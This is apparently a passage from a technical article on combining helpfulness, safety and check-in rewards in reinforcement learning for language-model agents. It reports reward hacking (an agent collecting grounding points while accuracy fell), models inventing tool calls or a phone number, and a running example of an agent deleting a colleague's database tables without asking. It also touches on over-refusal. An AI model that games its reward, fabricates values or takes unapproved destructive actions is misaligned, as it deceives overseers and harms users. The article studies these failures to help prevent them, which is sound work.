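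The following scores are invented for a dangerous request, with the reward equal to h × s. A complete answer might get h = 1.0 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A flat refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1.0, for the same reward. A refusal that points the user to something useful might get h = 0.6 and s = 1.0, for a reward of 0.6. The product alone makes the complete answer and the flat refusal equally poor, and the credit for indirect helpfulness gives the policy a higher-reward response to learn.

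OpenAI's earlier method trained models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. The company's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly reworded request for the same details.

Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, using two models that differed only in their safety training. The new model's replies were safer on *dual-use* prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe as the old model's on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe and 87% of the old one's. They found the new model's reply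 more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%.

GPT-5's reasoning version was also safer than o3, which used the old training method, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the training method.

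Neither comparison isolates the effect of multiplying the two scores, however, because the new method also changed the example replies the model imitated before reinforcement learning and added credit for indirect helpfulness. A weighted sum of the same two scores might have done nearly as well, and Yuan and colleagues don't report testing one.

For the four rollouts, the product gives 0.72, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.01, which is the desired order with no ties. GRPO still gives B a negative advantage, about −0.26, because A's score raises the average to 0.25. The completion scorer could change this by giving B credit for indirect helpfulness, such as listing the unused tables and naming the colleague to ask about the rest. If that raised B's completion score from 0.2 to 0.6, its product would be 0.54 and its advantage about +0.67.

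A product also depends on where each scale's zero is set. Adding 1 to every check-in score would leave the gaps between them unchanged, but the products would become 1.52, 0.38, 1.10 and 0.11, and C would beat B by a wide margin. If scores can be negative, multiplying two bad scores can also produce a good one. A developer therefore has to fix the zero of an ordinary reward model's scores before multiplying them.

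### Transforming scores before adding them

Reward-model scores can also be reshaped first and then added. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a definition of a good reply as one that people would prefer to some reference reply. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it is the score of a fairly strong reply from the starting model. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply with score r beats a reference with score r_ref with probability σ(r − r_ref). The transformed score is the logarithm of that probability:

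u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The logarithm follows from the drift penalty. The policy that best balances a reward u against the penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp(u / β), up to a constant. When u is the log of the probability that a reply is good and β is 1, this factor equals that probability, so a reply that is twice as likely to be good gets a factor twice as large.

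Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. The sum of two transformed scores is therefore the log of the probability that the reply is good on both aims, so addition acts like a logical AND. This holds only if judgments on the two aims are independent once the prompt and reply are fixed.

Wang and colleagues give an example with two replies. The first has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each aim, while the second has a 99% chance on one aim but only 45% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum wouldn't favor either reply. The chance of beating the reference on both aims is 81% for the first reply and about 45% for the second, so training on the transformed sum boosts the first 1.8 times as much.

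The transform also reduces the benefit of improving a reply that is already good. With β at 1, raising a reply's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such replies reliably, so training on the raw score strongly rewards the policy for exploiting noise.

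In experiments with small models, the transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums at producing replies that improved on the starting model in both helpfulness and harmlessness. It had this advantage even when the policy had barely drifted from the starting model. Wang and colleagues attribute that early advantage to the AND effect, since there is little reward hacking at that stage. Developers can still adjust the balance between the two aims, but they do it by changing the reference replies instead of the weights. Lowering the reference for one aim makes its score level off sooner, which shifts training toward the other.

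If we treat the scores of the four rollouts as probabilities, the logs of their products are −0.33, −1.71, −2.30 and −4.61. The order is the same as under the plain product, but GRPO's advantages change to +1.24 for A, +0.34 for B, −0.04 for C and −1.53 for D. D's very low score lowers the average, so the update now makes B more likely and hardly discourages C, the unasked deletion.

The independence assumption is also doubtful for agents. Whether C's cleanup was a good result and whether C needed to ask first both depend on whether the colleague was using the tables. If neither scorer has that information, both may make the same mistake.

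Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a different curve from economics, where a loaf of bread is worth much more to a starving person than to someone with a full pantry. They choose a threshold τ for an acceptable score and treat the two sides of it differently. With the curvature that worked best in their tests, the transform is:

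transformed score = ln(r − τ + 1), if r is above τ

transformed score = k × (r − τ), if r is at or below τ

Gains above the threshold τ count for less and less, while a penalty factor k magnifies any shortfall below it. The best settings in their search were τ = 0 and k = 2, and they transformed only the harmlessness score before adding it to the helpfulness score.

The resulting model beat one trained on a plain sum in 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that had a winner and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons that did. Counting ties as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties. When the researchers reduced k to 1, helpfulness fell sharply because the model often avoided answering. Removing the flattening of high scores changed little, so the extra penalty for very harmful replies mattered more.

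This method still adds scores, so a developer still has to choose how heavily to penalize a missing check-in. If we transform only the check-in score, with τ = 0.5 and k = 2, the four rollouts earn 1.14, 0.54, 0.20 and −0.70, which is the desired order. But B outscores C only if k is above about 1.16. With τ = 0, every check-in score would be above the threshold and C would outscore B.

### Rewarding good behavior only after success

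In all of these designs, a safety or check-in score limits the reward for helpfulness or task completion. Agent developers also build gates that do the reverse, rewarding good behavior only if the task succeeds.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did this after a simpler reward failed. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions using a search tool. The simpler reward was the sum of five parts. The agent gained points for word overlap between its answer and the correct one (F1) and for *grounding*, which is whether the retrieved text supported the answer. It lost points for the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

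The agent learned to collect the points for behavior without answering correctly. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the reward rose to about 0.50 and grounding reached about 88%, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that answers were being cut off and doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the problem was adding the scores together, because every part added to the reward whether or not the answer was right, and changing the weights would only change which points were easiest to collect.

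The new reward made the other four parts depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behavior rewards − behavior penalties)

The factor F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma preferred this smooth curve to an on/off switch because it still gives a nearly correct answer some reward for being well grounded. With the gate, the agent stopped sacrificing accuracy to gain behavior points. In a later comparison, training without the gate did not collapse but gave worse results, while training on F1 alone collapsed at around step 600, after the agent had begun making useless tool calls.

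The size of the improvement is uncertain. Two evaluations of the same final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. The final agent also used a separate method for stabilizing training.

Verma warns about *cold starts*. If a task is so hard that F1 is near zero on almost every rollout, the gate stays shut and the behavior rewards never reach the policy. Verma suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

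Tu, Li and Wen (2026) compared gates on mathematics problems in *H²R*. A judging model rated the reasoning in each solution from 1 to 5. With a hard gate, that rating added to the reward only if the final answer or proof was correct. Accuracy was 45.65% with the hard gate, 41.30% with a soft gate that gave incorrect solutions some credit, and 39.13% with a plain weighted sum. Without a gate, 34.2% of the incorrect solutions scored 3 or more for reasoning. The ranking supports the hard gate, but the researchers trained on 105 of their 151 problems. If they tested on the other 46, the hard gate led by only about two or three problems.

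Gating on correctness makes sense in these cases because elegant reasoning toward a false proof and a well-cited wrong answer both have little value. But a good question can be valuable even if the task then fails. When a user refuses permission, that is often why the task fails.

Under Verma's formula, with the completion score in place of F1 and the check-in score as the only behavior reward, rollout A earns 1.30, C 1.07, B 0.30 and D 0.11. The gate reduces B's check-in credit from 0.9 to 0.10, and GRPO gives B an advantage of about −0.79 and C about +0.76. In the plain sum, a check-in weight above 1 was enough to put B ahead of C, but here the weight would have to exceed 30. If B failed an on/off gate, no weight would be enough.

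The gate shrinks penalties in the same way. An agent that asks the user needless questions and then fails loses little or nothing for them, though it would have lost points for the same questions if it had succeeded.

This direction harms plain clarification less, because good clarifying questions make success more likely, so the gate is usually open when they deserve credit. The policy still loses credit for a good question if it then makes a clumsy mistake, but over many rollouts training should favor good questions.

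### Putting the check-in first

One alternative is to reward questions separately from the outcome. In addition to the bonus for asking about ambiguous queries, Li and colleagues score each question by how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the question earns credit for the increase in log probability. The credit goes to the turn where the model asked the question, so a useful question can earn something even if the final answer is wrong. But a reply such as "no, leave those tables alone" may not make any target answer more probable, so this kind of measure could give no credit to the most important check-ins.

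*When and What to Ask* (2026) also scores questions turn by turn. A question earns 1.0 if it covers every missing point, earns 0.8 if it covers only some, and loses 0.8 if it covers none. Answering too early loses 2.0, twice what a correct final answer earns. With a penalty that large, a lucky guess can't make up for failing to ask, so the summed reward behaves much like a gate.

In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) use an actual gate, which requires the agent to check in first when it lacks information. They trained agents on tasks in five kinds of situation, where the agent should act because it has everything it needs, ask the user for a missing value, look something up, decline because no suitable tool exists, or stop because the work is already done. If the agent tries to act before getting information it needs, the rollout ends with a reward of zero. If it asks first,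 the reward still depends on completing the task correctly, and unnecessary tool calls reduce it.

They had found that noticing a required value was missing didn't reliably lead a model to ask for it. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 recognized the gap in its reasoning 95% of the time but asked the user only 65% of the time. In one case, it concluded that it should ask for a phone number but then made one up. A reward that scored only the quality of the reasoning would have missed this error.

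The table shows Verma's correctness gate beside two versions of a check-in gate. In the first version, as in the ask-first situations of Lu and colleagues, a rollout earns nothing unless it also finishes the task. In the second, a rollout that passes the gate keeps its full completion score, however low. Both versions ignore the small deductions for extra steps.

| Rollout | Correctness gate | Check-in gate, success required | Check-in gate, partial completion counts |
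|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, finishes | 1.30 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B: asks, hands back | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C: doesn't ask, finishes | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
| D: doesn't ask, fails | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

Both check-in gates remove the reward for deleting without asking. But if success is required, B ties with C, and the agent learns nothing about what to do after the user refuses permission. Lu and colleagues reward an agent for making no further calls when the right response is to decline or stop. A developer could treat a refusal of permission the same way and count handing the task back as success. B would then earn nearly as much as A. The developer would have to recognize refusals reliably and make sure that the agent couldn't provoke one just to finish early.

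With this reward alone, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 53.0% on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, and from 66.4% to 71.0% at choosing between acting, asking and declining. The gains also reflect the new training tasks, and Lu and colleagues didn't separately test the zero score for acting too early. On another test, the model made up tool calls 62.2% of the time when it had no tool available, up from 59.8% before training. This rate also rose in the smaller and larger models the researchers trained.

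A check-in gate can also have a cold start. If the agent never asks when it should, every rollout in the group gets zero reward, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. To address this, Lu and colleagues added a signal that doesn't depend on the outcome. A frozen copy of the starting model scores each of the agent's tokens twice, once given the real situation and once given a matching one where the missing value was available. Training then raises the probability of tokens that fit the real situation better than the matching one, and lowers the probability of the others. This can penalize an invented phone number even if no rollout in the group asked for the real one. With this signal added, the rate of made-up tool calls fell to 56.1%, below its level before training.

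## Constraints: a safety limit whose weight adjusts during training

A weighted sum of completion and check-in scores works only if the developer picks a good weight. The right weight depends on how much asking reduces completion, which nobody knows before training. In Safe RLHF, the developer instead sets a limit on average harm, and training raises or lowers the weight on harm until the policy meets that limit. For check-ins, the equivalent would be a limit on how badly, or how often, the agent fails to ask.

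### Safe RLHF's limit and multiplier

Dai and colleagues started from a strict goal, which was to maximize helpfulness while keeping every reply to every prompt on the harmless side of their cost model's scale, at a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible reply, so they relaxed the goal to one about averages:

maximize average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

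The margin d makes the limit stricter. With d = 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower, so fewer replies can have a cost above zero.

A standard technique folds the limit into the objective. It gives the limit a weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and looks for the policy that does best against the least favorable λ:

minimize over policies, maximize over λ ≥ 0: −average reward + λ × (average cost + d)

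If the policy exceeds the limit, the part in brackets is positive, and a larger λ makes the total worse without end. If the policy is within the limit, the least favorable λ is zero and only the reward counts. So the best policy is the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit. In practice, training alternates small changes to the policy with small changes to λ:

1. The policy writes two replies to each prompt in a batch.
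2. The reward model and the cost model each score the complete reply. Half of the penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces the reward, and the other half adds to the cost.
3. PPO computes one objective from the rewards and another from the costs, each with its own advantages.
4. The policy takes a step to increase (reward objective − λ × cost objective) / (1 + λ). A further term trains it to imitate example replies.
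5. The multiplier changes by the rule ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × λ × (average cost + d), where the average cost is a moving average over recent outputs and α sets the speed.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy's steps about the same size as λ grows. At λ = 1, the reward and the cost each have half the weight, and at λ = 9, the reward has a tenth of the weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which adds multipliers to GRPO, describes a similar normalization.

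The logarithm in the last step keeps λ positive. If λ is 1 and α is 0.04, λ rises to 1.08 when the average cost is two points over the limit and falls to 0.92 when it is two points under. The steps shrink as λ falls. At λ = 0.1, the same two-point excess raises λ by less than 1%, so a multiplier that has fallen close to zero recovers slowly if harmful replies return.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a related method and plots λ during training. λ rose while the cost was above the limit and fell once the cost dropped below it. Looser limits gave more helpful but less harmless models.

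### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of the method on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model built on Meta's first LLaMA. They set d to 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two. The share of replies to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

Human judges also compared the models' replies in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The final model gained 363.86 points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer its reply to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

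These totals also reflect the new data and scorers in each round, so a comparison with fixed weights is better evidence of the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained policies on reward − ν × cost with seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest values improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF when GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca.

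That is a practical advantage, though seven points are a coarse search, and in theory a well-chosen fixed weight can often reach the same optimum. The multiplier may have helped mainly by finding a suitable weight, or by changing it as the policy changed. *CAPO* (2026), which searches for system prompts that keep an agent within set limits, similarly found that methods with fixed penalties failed to keep agents within their limits across all the domains tested, while adjusting the multipliers in response to measured violations succeeded.

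Dai and colleagues also trained a policy with ordinary RLHF on overall preferences. That policy became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF, as with the plain safety classifier described earlier. Without safety labels to set the cost model's zero point, there would be no limit against which to adjust λ, and the method would reduce to a fixed weighted sum.

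All of this evidence comes from single-turn conversations with a model that was already dated in 2023. Dai and colleagues left longer conversations to future work, and their experiments involved no tools or mid-task questions to users.

### The four rollouts under a limit

To put the database example in this form, let the cost of a rollout be 0.5 minus its check-in score. A and B, which ask, each have a cost of −0.4. C and D, which don't, each have a cost of 0.4. At any fixed λ, a rollout's combined score is:

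completion − λ × cost = completion + λ × check-in − 0.5λ

The last term is the same for every rollout, so this is the weighted sum from the first section with w = λ. As before, A beats C once λ exceeds 0.25, and B beats C only once λ exceeds 1. The constraint adds a rule for where λ stops.

Suppose first that d is 0 and users always approve, so asking always produces A. A policy that produces A half the time and C half the time has an average cost of zero and an average reward of 0.9, the highest possible within the limit. This policy meets the limit while skipping half of its check-ins, and λ settles at 0.25, where A and C tie. If λ rose above 0.25, the policy would ask more often, the average cost would drop below the limit, and λ would come back down.

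If a share r of users refuse, asking earns less on average, 0.8 − 0.6r, and λ settles higher. The tie with C then comes at λ = 0.25 + 0.75r, which is 0.625 when half the users refuse. The main attraction of an adjustable weight is that the developer doesn't need to know the refusal rate in advance. But λ still stays below 1, the value needed for B to beat C, unless every user refuses.

A larger margin reduces the share of check-ins that the policy can skip. The table again assumes that users always approve.

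| Margin d | Check-ins the policy can skip | Highest average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.85 |
| 0.36 | 5% | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.80 |

A margin of d = 0.4 allows no skipped check-ins, but it also means λ can rise and never fall, because the lowest possible average cost is −0.4 and so average cost + d never goes below zero. A single skipped check-in during exploration, or a single scoring error, raises λ permanently.

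Easy tasks weaken the limit further. Suppose nine tasks in ten need no check-in, and the agent scores 0.9 on each of them for correctly going ahead, which gives each a cost of −0.4. If the agent also goes ahead on the remaining tasks, where a check-in was needed, the average cost is still −0.32. A policy that never checks in can therefore meet the limit with any margin up to 0.32.

### Penalizing each violation

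*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets the safety limit even though the second reply is unsafe.

Their method, RePO, replaces each reply's cost with max(cost, 0). Very safe replies then add zero to the average instead of lowering it, so the average reaches zero only if no reply is unsafe. Training applies the cost only to unsafe replies and judges the rest on helpfulness alone. The weight λ grows with the average violation, up to a cap, and never falls. Peng and colleagues point out that this makes it a growing penalty rather than a true Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory of multipliers assumes that some policy can stay strictly below the limit,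 which is probably impossible when the limit applies to every reply.

One of their experiments tested compensation directly, starting with a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost made the model no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe replies.

The next table compares the shares of replies that the Safe RLHF cost model and GPT-4 each judged safe after full training. The two sets of prompts differ in part.

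| Starting model and method | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% |

GPT-4's figures are the better evidence because the cost model also supplied the training signal. They are lower than the cost model's for both methods but still show RePO ahead by more than 20 points. Helpfulness, as scored by the reward model, rose slightly on both models under RePO and fell under Safe RLHF.

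For the database agent, RePO prevents easy tasks from offsetting a violation on another task. Nine tasks contribute zero, the tenth contributes 0.4, and the average violation of 0.04 keeps raising λ. Under this penalty, A beats C once λ exceeds 0.5 and B beats C once it exceeds 2, so the cap has to be higher than 2. The drawback is that if the scorer wrongly marks a few percent of good rollouts as violations, λ climbs to its cap however well the agent behaves.

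Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a function that ignores negative values, but they apply it after averaging. Their objective is:

average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

Here λ is a constant. They argue that the theory behind an adjusted multiplier guarantees safety only on average over training, while a developer deploys a single model. By their theorem, if rewards never exceed R in size and λ is at least R / ε, the best policy for that λ exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit.

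The order of the two operations changes the result. For the replies with costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, RePO's average violation is 2.5, while this penalty is zero. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety on average, not for each reply. The penalty vanishes as soon as the average reaches the limit. In the database example with approving users and a limit of zero, every λ above 0.25 therefore leads to the same half-and-half mix of A and C, so making the constant very large would not make the agent ask more.

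Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, it won 54.4% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59.5% on harmlessness. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, 106 of its replies were rated safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but those ratings came from Pandit and colleagues' own cost model.

They had also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 replies labeled safe or unsafe, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the fixed penalty. They argue that ranking pairs can push a safe reply's cost above zero just because another reply was safer, and that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of labels. In one example, the Safe RLHF cost model marked as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. Dai and colleagues, however, found that a plain classifier did worse in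 training. Differences in the training data may explain the conflicting results.

### Sampling error and rare harms

A policy can also appear to meet its limit because of a lucky sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, the method adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average, so the policy has to stay below the limit by a margin that reflects the uncertainty. After training, the model answers held-out prompts, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its true average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

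If the developer chooses a tolerance of 10%, the procedure returns a model that breaks the limit in at most 10% of runs, assuming that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. In 30 trials with a small model, it never returned an unsafe one. That is just enough trials to support the guarantee, since a procedure with a true failure rate of 9.5% would have no failures in 30 trials about one time in twenty. In single runs at five increasingly strict limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 100 prompts. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF's on 55 and Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

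The guarantee still covers only the average cost. With approving users, a limit of zero and 4,000 test tasks, a database agent that skipped 47% of its check-ins would almost certainly pass. The guarantee is also only as meaningful as the cost model's scale. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point of its scale. An agent can therefore meet the limit with high statistical confidence while it remains unclear what the limit means in practice.

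Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new policy and of a reference policy from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. Ideally, the new policy has a lower cost at every position. Only the differences between the two policies' costs matter, so adding a constant to every cost would change nothing, and the zero point of the cost scale can be arbitrary.

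The constraint used in training is looser than this ideal. It adds up the gaps at positions where the new policy is better, ignores the positions where it is worse, and requires the total to reach a set amount. If the reference policy's costs are 1 and 3 and the new policy's are −5 and 4, the total is large even though the worst reply got worse. Developers can reduce the problem by giving more weight to high-cost replies or by comparing only the worst few percent of replies. Chittepu and colleagues report that RAD made models more harmless than Safe RLHF did, including on a separate benchmark of harmful requests, while helpfulness remained competitive.

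For check-ins, putting extra weight on the worst cases helps only if the costs reflect severity. In the example, every missed check-in has a cost of 0.4, so the share of missed check-ins determines the whole distribution of costs, and the extra weight adds nothing to a limit on the average. If deleting a production database had a much higher cost than renaming a file, the extra weight would stop an agent from making up for one deletion with many careful renamings.

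### Applying the limit after training

A developer can also apply the trade-off when the model is in use, without changing the policy's weights. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sample several replies from a frozen model and pick the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. They use a small set of prompts to find λ. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit.

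With Llama 3.2 3B, that value was 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety. The choice of λ made little difference to GPT-4o mini's ratings of the replies. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models, so both ratings may have measured overall quality.

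Changing the limit this way takes a short search instead of a new training run. But picking among finished rollouts doesn't work for an agent with real tools, because rollout C deletes the tables before the scorer evaluates it. The agent would have to generate several possible next steps, such as asking the user or deleting the tables, and score them before carrying one out. The scorer would have to predict the result of each step.

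### Limits on how often an agent asks

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, apply an adjustable multiplier directly to an agent's questions, though they use it to limit asking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems with deliberately ambiguous, contradictory or cut-off descriptions taken from a benchmark. At each turn the model either asked a question, which GPT-4o mini answered from the full description, or submitted code. The reward was the share of hidden tests that the code passed. The penalty was based on the number of separate questions, so the model couldn't reduce it by packing three into one message.

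After each batch of 32 problems, the multiplier changed by this rule:

new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (average questions per problem − budget), kept between 0 and 10

The results on 417 new problems were as follows. Where two figures appear, they come from two training runs.

| Budget | Questions per problem | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3%, 71.9% |
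| 0.75 | 0.78, 0.72 | 76.1%, 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.86, 1.07 | 77.8%, 76.4% |

With a budget of 0.75, the model asked less than before training and passed more tests. It also directed its questions better, asking more often about problems with two or three defects, even though these weren't labeled. One problem had no task description. The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, while a model trained with a budget of 1.0 asked what the task was.

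Much of the gain in tests passed came from ordinary reinforcement learning and not from the limit, which determined how many questions the model asked along the way. With budgets of 1.5 and 2.0, λ stayed near zero, and the trained model still passed more tests than the untrained one.

Budgets of 0 and 0.25 made the model worse than it was before training. The model with a budget of 0.25 stayed within that limit on the validation problems but asked 0.42 questions per problem in the final test, where no multiplier was applied. One possible reason is that the training update left out the tokens with which the model chose between asking and answering, so the penalty changed that choice only indirectly, through weights shared with the rest of the output.

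A budget of this kind protects users from too many questions, but it would discourage requests for permission in particular. Every question carries the same penalty, and only those that help the code pass its tests add reward to offset it, so requests for approval would be among the first to disappear as λ rose.

Protecting check-ins requires a limit in the other direction, with λ rising when the agent asks too little. An agent could meet a minimum number of questions per task by asking pointless ones, so it is better to limit the share of tasks in which the agent skips a check-in it needed. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses this kind of limit to keep agents within budget. Its multiplier rises when the share of rollouts that exceed their budget is above a tolerance δ and falls when the share is below it. Each budget level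 has its own multiplier, which responds only to overruns at that level.

A developer could copy both features, with a tolerance of, say, 1% for missed check-ins before deletions and a looser one for missed clarifications. Counting only the tasks that need a check-in would stop other tasks from diluting the rate, and separate multipliers would stop good clarifying questions from making up for unapproved deletions. The tolerance would also be easy to interpret, unlike a margin on an average score. But rare kinds of tasks would supply few examples per batch. In a batch of 32 rollouts, one missed check-in is a miss rate of about 3%, so a multiplier enforcing a 1% tolerance would have to use an average over many batches, which would make it slow to respond.

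## Strict priority, and what a weighted sum can express

At any fixed multiplier, Safe RLHF's objective is a weighted sum, so one blended reward with the right weights can do nearly everything the separated design does if the goal is a limit on an average. A blended reward has more trouble with a *lexicographic order*, a strict priority in which completion matters only between options that tie on checking in. A weighted sum can enforce that order only if the completion score is bounded and differences in the check-in score can't be arbitrarily small.

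### The Pareto front

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. The scores of all such policies form the *Pareto front*. Suppose the database agent's users always approve, and the agent can choose from three policies. It can ask a full question (as in rollout A), ask nothing (as in rollout C), or ask a vague question that few users would think to object to.

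| Policy | Completion | Check-in | Sum, w = 0.1 | Sum, w = 0.25 | Sum, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Vague question | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| No question | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

All three are on the front, but no weight gives the vague question the highest sum, because it beats asking nothing only if w is above 0.34 and beats the full question only if w is below 0.18. On a graph of the two scores, the vague question lies below the straight line that joins the other two. Maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point that lies below a line joining two other available points.

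*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses this as one argument against Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton's proposal that maximizing a single reward is enough to produce intelligence.

The dent disappears if a policy can choose between actions at random. An agent that asks the full question 60% of the time and nothing otherwise averages 0.88 on completion and 0.58 on check-ins, which beats asking the vague question. Language models sample their outputs, so they can do this. But 40% of users would get no question, and the mixture is better only if the average check-in score captures what users care about.

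### When a fixed weight is enough

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that randomizing removes such dents in general. Take the database agent with approving users and require an average check-in score of at least 0.5. For any weight λ, consider the highest value that any policy can reach on:

average completion + λ × (average check-in − 0.5)

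This value is never below the best completion score within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit earns its completion score plus a term that is zero or positive. The *duality gap* is the lowest such value over all λ minus that best score. In the example, the value is 1.0 at λ = 0, 0.9 at λ = 0.25 and 1.2 at λ = 1, and 0.9 is the lowest for any λ. The best completion score within the limit is also 0.9, from asking half the time, so the gap is zero. If the agent couldn't randomize, its best score within the limit would be 0.8, and the gap would be 0.1.

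The proof uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counted less. For any two policies and any proportion, a third policy exists whose frequencies mix theirs in that proportion. Average rewards are linear in these frequencies, so the third policy's scores lie on the straight line between theirs, and the front can't curve inward.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards, policies that can randomize, and at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare. The margin of d = 0.4 in the previous section violated the last condition, so λ could rise but never fall. For policies computed by a neural network, Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is at most proportional to the network's error in approximating the ideal policy. They caution that many networks output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, which limits the policies they can represent.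 This matters less for language models, which assign a probability to every token.

The result also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the policy must do well in the worst case across a range of possible environments, and the gap is not zero. A developer who wants a check-in limit to hold for any plausible rate of refusals faces a similar worst-case problem.

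### Finding the weight and breaking ties

Even when a suitable weight exists, the developer still has to find it. Varying the weights or the limits traces out the same Pareto front, but Paternain and colleagues note that the relationship between the two isn't simple. In the database example, the right weight changed with the refusal rate.

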